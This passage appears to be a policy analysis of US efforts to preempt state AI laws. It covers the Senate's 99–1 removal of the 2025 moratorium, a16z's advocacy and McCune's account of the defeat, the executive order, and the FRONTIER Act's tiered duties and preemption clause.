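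That evening she joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Ed Markey and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in offering an amendment to remove the entire section, Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported. The Senate agreed to it shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists the result as 99–1, on record vote 363. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removal, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

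### What a16z did to support it

a16z publicly backed the moratorium through a coalition called the American Innovators Network. The firm and the startup investor Y Combinator had helped launch it that spring along with several AI companies, according to Axios' *Little Tech launches new policy coalition* (2025). In the American Innovators Network's *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, which names a16z as a partner, the coalition urged senators of both parties to support Cruz's provision. It promised to have advocates in all fifty states contact their senators. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen was also among the supporters named by Bellan and Zeff (2025), in *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*.

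The firm's lobbying disclosures are less conclusive. It spent $790,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, up from $650,000 in the first, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). Axios's one sentence on a16z's filing mentioned digital assets and anti-money-laundering proposals but not the moratorium, although the article did report that Anthropic had lobbied on the budget bill's AI provisions. Such brief coverage isn't good evidence that a16z didn't lobby on the moratorium.

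McCune spoke as a participant that September, when he discussed what the coalition had to do to be better placed next time. None of this shows what he personally did in June.

### McCune's explanation of the defeat

On a16z's September 2025 podcast, McCune said the main problem was that the people who wanted some kind of moratorium or preemption, inside and outside the industry, "were just not organized."

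The moratorium had many business supporters. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Retail Federation and the Consumer Technology Association, among others. Issue One, a group critical of the industry, says in *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* that Big Tech also pushed for the provision.

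McCune may be right that the moratorium's supporters didn't coordinate. Senators could find two different accounts of the provision on the same page. Cruz's committee described an "optional" program for states that wanted federal money, while the Chamber of Commerce endorsed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI rules.

McCune also blamed the "doomer crowd or the safety crowd," which he said had spent a decade building influence and had brought other industries into the fight. Advocacy groups did campaign hard. MacKenzie reports in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen gathered 25,000 petitions in two weeks. McCune didn't name the other industries, but Blackburn's mention of "creators" suggests that music, a major industry in Tennessee, was one of them.

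The objections on record concern state laws and broadband grants, and have little to do with AI destroying humanity. Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that states could now fight robocalls and deepfakes and regulate self-driving cars. On the right, Cochrane (2025), in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, argued that Congress would be sidelining common-sense safeguards. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and some worried about the broadband grants.

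Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* noted that Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators also opposed the moratorium. Cruz's list of the people who "hated the moratorium" included China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, but not these Republicans.

McCune also cites misperception, which may have swayed some of the public but doesn't explain Blackburn's opposition, since she had negotiated the text with Cruz and presumably knew what it said. She objected that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed federal ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law, and the moratorium included neither.

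McCune's argument about the budget bill is stronger. He said "one or two" Republican senators were enough to sink the moratorium, since no Democrat was going to vote for a huge Republican tax package because of an AI provision. That somewhat understates the number. According to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025), removing the provision required four Republican votes if every Democrat voted to remove it.

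Reconciliation meant Republicans didn't need Democratic votes, but it also helped create the objections that killed the provision. Cruz needed a connection to the budget, so he tied the moratorium to broadband money, which alarmed senators who wanted that money spent. The Byrd rule would also have made it hard to add real federal rules on AI, because disclosure standards and child-safety duties aren't budget measures, so Republicans had little to offer senators like Blackburn.

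### Did it almost pass?

Many of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium, including Cruz, hadn't always opposed it. Once Blackburn had left the deal and the amendment to remove the moratorium was clearly going to pass, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting no. Republican leaders also had a larger bill to save. Tillis and Rand Paul of Kentucky had said they would vote against the whole package, so the leaders could lose only one more Republican vote and still pass it.

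We can't infer much about support for preemption from Tillis's vote either. He opposed the broader budget bill and had just announced that he wouldn't run again, which he said gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes," the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

McCune's claim in spring 2026 that the moratorium "almost got done" is fairer than the vote suggests. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the five-year compromise had momentum until Blackburn withdrew. In late June she, Paul and Josh Hawley of Missouri had asked Thune to drop the provision, and Collins later co-sponsored the amendment to remove it. If Blackburn had kept to her deal and the other three Republicans had joined all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, the vote would have been 50–50 and the amendment would have failed.

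This is guesswork. Other Republicans might have voted to remove the provision, or Hawley and Paul might have accepted the compromise. The House, which had passed its own bill by a single vote, would also have had to approve the Senate's changes. By the time the provision came close to passing, the flat ten-year ban that the House had approved had become a five-year pause with exemptions, tied to federal money.

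### Was it "the right thing to do"?

McCune sounded doubtful about the moratorium in September 2025. He said people thought it would have prohibited all state law for ten years, which was "a long period of time," and he wasn't sure a16z would "completely agree" with such a policy. He then said people had misinterpreted the text. His doubts were therefore partly about a ban on all state law that the text didn't contain, although the moratorium would have lasted ten years.

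By spring 2026 McCune thought the moratorium "ultimately was the right thing to do," though it would have been only a "temporary reprieve" and wouldn't have solved the whole problem. Someone can favor a pause and still think ten years is too long. AEI's commentary took roughly that position, calling the term "probably longer than optimal." McCune has grown warmer toward the provision, but he didn't say on either occasion how long a pause should last.

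Ten years is a long time to suspend state AI rules, given that ChatGPT was less than three years old when the Senate voted. The moratorium also set no deadline for Congress to write the federal framework that McCune wants, and it could have made that framework less likely. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress tends to regulate a new technology when the industry fears multiplying state rules more than a single federal one. With state rules suspended, companies would have had much less reason to ask Congress for federal rules.

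## Would later federal proposals give McCune what he asks for?

After the moratorium failed, Republicans kept looking for other ways to block state AI laws, but none had become law by early December 2026. The White House's recommendations to Congress come closest to what McCune wants, but they are not binding. The leading House bill would replace the state safety laws he dislikes with federal duties that are stricter in several respects. The proposals can be compared by which state laws each would displace, what federal rules would replace them, and for how long.

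### The defense bill and the executive order

The next attempt, which McCune helped coordinate, was to put preemption in the defense bill of late 2025. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so lawmakers often try to attach unrelated measures to it. But unlike the budget bill, it needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so supporters had to win over Democrats. Republican leaders left preemption out of the bill.

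President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of fighting state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws were "onerous" would also lose access to some funding from BEAD, the broadband program that Ted Cruz had tied to the moratorium.

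An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, whereas an executive order is mainly an instruction to the executive branch. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. California could therefore keep enforcing SB 53, its law on frontier models, until the Justice Department persuaded a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), likewise wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

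The order therefore does not override any state law by itself or set federal rules for AI companies, and a later president could revoke it. It can still pressure states. Colorado rewrote its AI act after xAI and the Justice Department sued, before any court had ruled on their arguments.

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's original act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, so a judge could disagree with it. Colorado had also replaced its act seven weeks before the vote.

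### The framework McCune praised

The White House published a legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." McCune told a16z's audience that the president deserved "a lot of credit" and that the document had enough substance for Congress to start work. He liked its focus on children, communities, copyright and censorship.

Perault explained that under the framework, Congress would displace state AI laws that impose undue burdens but leave states their traditional police powers and zoning laws. He was pleased that the framework contained few proposals about how companies develop AI. It would therefore remove state rules on development and put little in their place, much like a16z's own roadmap. EPIC objected to this and called the framework "light on protection."

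McCune thinks White House support matters more than it did twenty or thirty years ago, because presidents now set broad policy and Congress fills in details. But Congress still has to pass a law, and he gave three reasons Democrats were holding back: the framework lacked detail, it had no safety rules like those in SB 53, and it came from Trump.

McCune had long criticized such rules, and Perault said the firm would "strongly oppose" adding them. Both men hoped to win over Democrats in other ways. Perault suggested more money for agencies that enforce existing law. McCune suggested a strong version of the Kids Online Safety Act and a permanent legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models.

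### The June draft

Democrats got the safety rules into a draft bill anyway, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released in June 2026. It would have preempted state laws on model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft would have given CAISI its legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It would also have required large frontier developers to write and carry out plans for addressing risks before releasing new models, and to report critical safety incidents.

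The draft covered a wide range of state rules on development. DLA Piper's legal analysis, *US Federal*, concluded that it could preempt all three state frontier laws but would leave companion chatbot laws alone. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) also listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law has no size threshold, so startups must comply just as the largest labs do. Preempting it would have given McCune's five people in a garage some relief.

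Three years isn't long for a company planning a product, though. Unless Congress acted again, states could have gone back to regulating development afterward. McCune had already called the moratorium, which would have lasted longer, a "temporary reprieve."

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the ones below it:

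- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** have also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department.
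- **Very large frontier developers** have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must hire a verification organization licensed by the government, which reports on them at least every six months.

The first few items in the model report, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions, resemble the "nutrition label" in a16z's roadmap. But the developer must also publish its assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

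The audits and the verification check different things. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to test whether each model can help build biological weapons. The yearly auditor checks whether the company ran the tests, while the licensed verifier judges whether the tests and safeguards are good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If the verifier finds a weakness, the company has 14 days to explain how it will respond.

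The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order 90 days, with renewals allowed. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds by another route, a limit developers might welcome.

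The FRONTIER Act goes far beyond what McCune asked for. It regulates development directly, before anyone has been harmed. Perault says a16z considers a rule to be licensing when a model must reach a required score before release. The Act has no such test, but it lets the government halt a model and bars large developers from building or running one without registering and paying a fee.

McCune would have a harder time arguing that the bill would crush startups. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Regulators could raise the size thresholds but not lower them. The rules might still apply to a well-funded challenger, the sixth company that Perault worries about,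 but that challenger wouldn't need a licensed verifier until it had spent $10 billion. The heaviest costs would fall on companies like OpenAI, in which a16z has invested.

### Which state laws Section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office identifies California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targeted laws.

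The word "new" could let California argue that SB 53's obligations aren't covered, since they existed before the federal law. The ban on enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them, weighs against this reading, and so does the sponsors' summary. But a court might not give the summary much weight, and Congress could avoid the argument by deleting "new".

Within its three areas, the bill sets the kind of ceiling McCune needs. Section 9 defines a developer as almost anyone who builds or owns an AI model, with no minimum size, so a state couldn't require catastrophic-risk audits from a startup too small for the federal rules. It also couldn't require a developer to get state approval before releasing a model if the purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk.

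Outside those areas, states would keep most of their power. The bill preserves generally applicable laws, rules on the use of AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for state governments' own AI systems. Companion-chatbot laws would mostly stand. AB 2013 would also stand in most cases, because the training-data summary it requires usually has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The narrower bill would therefore keep a rule that startups must follow and that the June draft would have removed. McCune objects to what many state laws cost small companies, and this bill would do little to reduce that cost.

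The narrowing won the bill support from Public Knowledge, a technology advocacy group. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office reported that the change addressed the group's central concern.

The bill's preemption has no end date, unlike the June draft's. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to this in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. He also objected that state laws would be preempted immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines support his second objection. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the largest would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on work. In the meantime, California would be unable to enforce SB 53's requirements for safety reports. Congress could fix this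 by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

### Trahan's call for a floor

On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a new summary that called for "floor preemption," which would let stricter state laws survive, Broadband Breakfast reported.

Making the federal rules a floor would remove most of what the bill offers McCune. Suppose New York required yearly safety audits from any company that had spent $50 million on AI. The July version would have blocked that law. Under a floor, New York could argue that its law is more protective because it covers more companies. A startup exempt from the federal audits would then have to pay for the state's. The largest developers would face both the federal rules and any stricter state rules.

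A floor would also require someone to decide which law is more protective. A state might require developers to report incidents within 24 hours instead of 72, but count fewer events as incidents. Companies and states could spend years in court over whether such a law is more protective, and McCune wants a national standard partly to avoid that kind of uncertainty.

McCune spoke in the spring, before the FRONTIER Act, which leaves him with a difficult choice. If he accepts the July version, he gets a permanent ceiling on a few state laws in exchange for federal duties of the kind he has criticized. If he holds out for lighter duties, he may end up with the same duties and only a federal floor that states could exceed. He could reasonably prefer no law to that outcome, though the patchwork of state laws he complains about would then keep growing.

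### What the Senate and the new Congress might do

Senate negotiators have also moved away from McCune's position. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws. But the bill would also give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell which state laws the bill would displace or for how long. A year earlier, Cruz had proposed pausing state AI laws without federal rules to replace them.

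The House hadn't got far either. Its committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees on July 23. In late November, Broadband Breakfast described it as the leading House bill and said it was being rewritten to protect stronger state rules. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January.

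*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reported that Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress in January. a16z had tried to shape the election through Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). The group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from a16z, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others. It picked Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target. It backs candidates from both parties who favor a national framework, so the Democratic victory doesn't by itself show whether its spending worked.

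The victory gives Democrats, Trahan's party, control over which bills reach a vote, but they can't pass a floor on their own because Senate Republicans can filibuster and Trump can veto. Republicans also can't pass a ceiling without Democrats. A deal is still possible because each side wants something from the other, but Democrats have less reason than before to accept preemption in exchange for weak federal rules.

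In spring 2026 McCune predicted that Congress would eventually pass a law. He said he would not be surprised if it happened by the end of the year or took another two years. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the early date looked very unlikely. His forecast could still come true by spring 2028, but it allowed for so many outcomes that being right would be little evidence of good judgment. He took a bigger risk when he said all 50 states would pass an AI bill in 2026. Only 29 had done so by July 1, and four legislatures, including Texas's, hold no regular session in even-numbered years.
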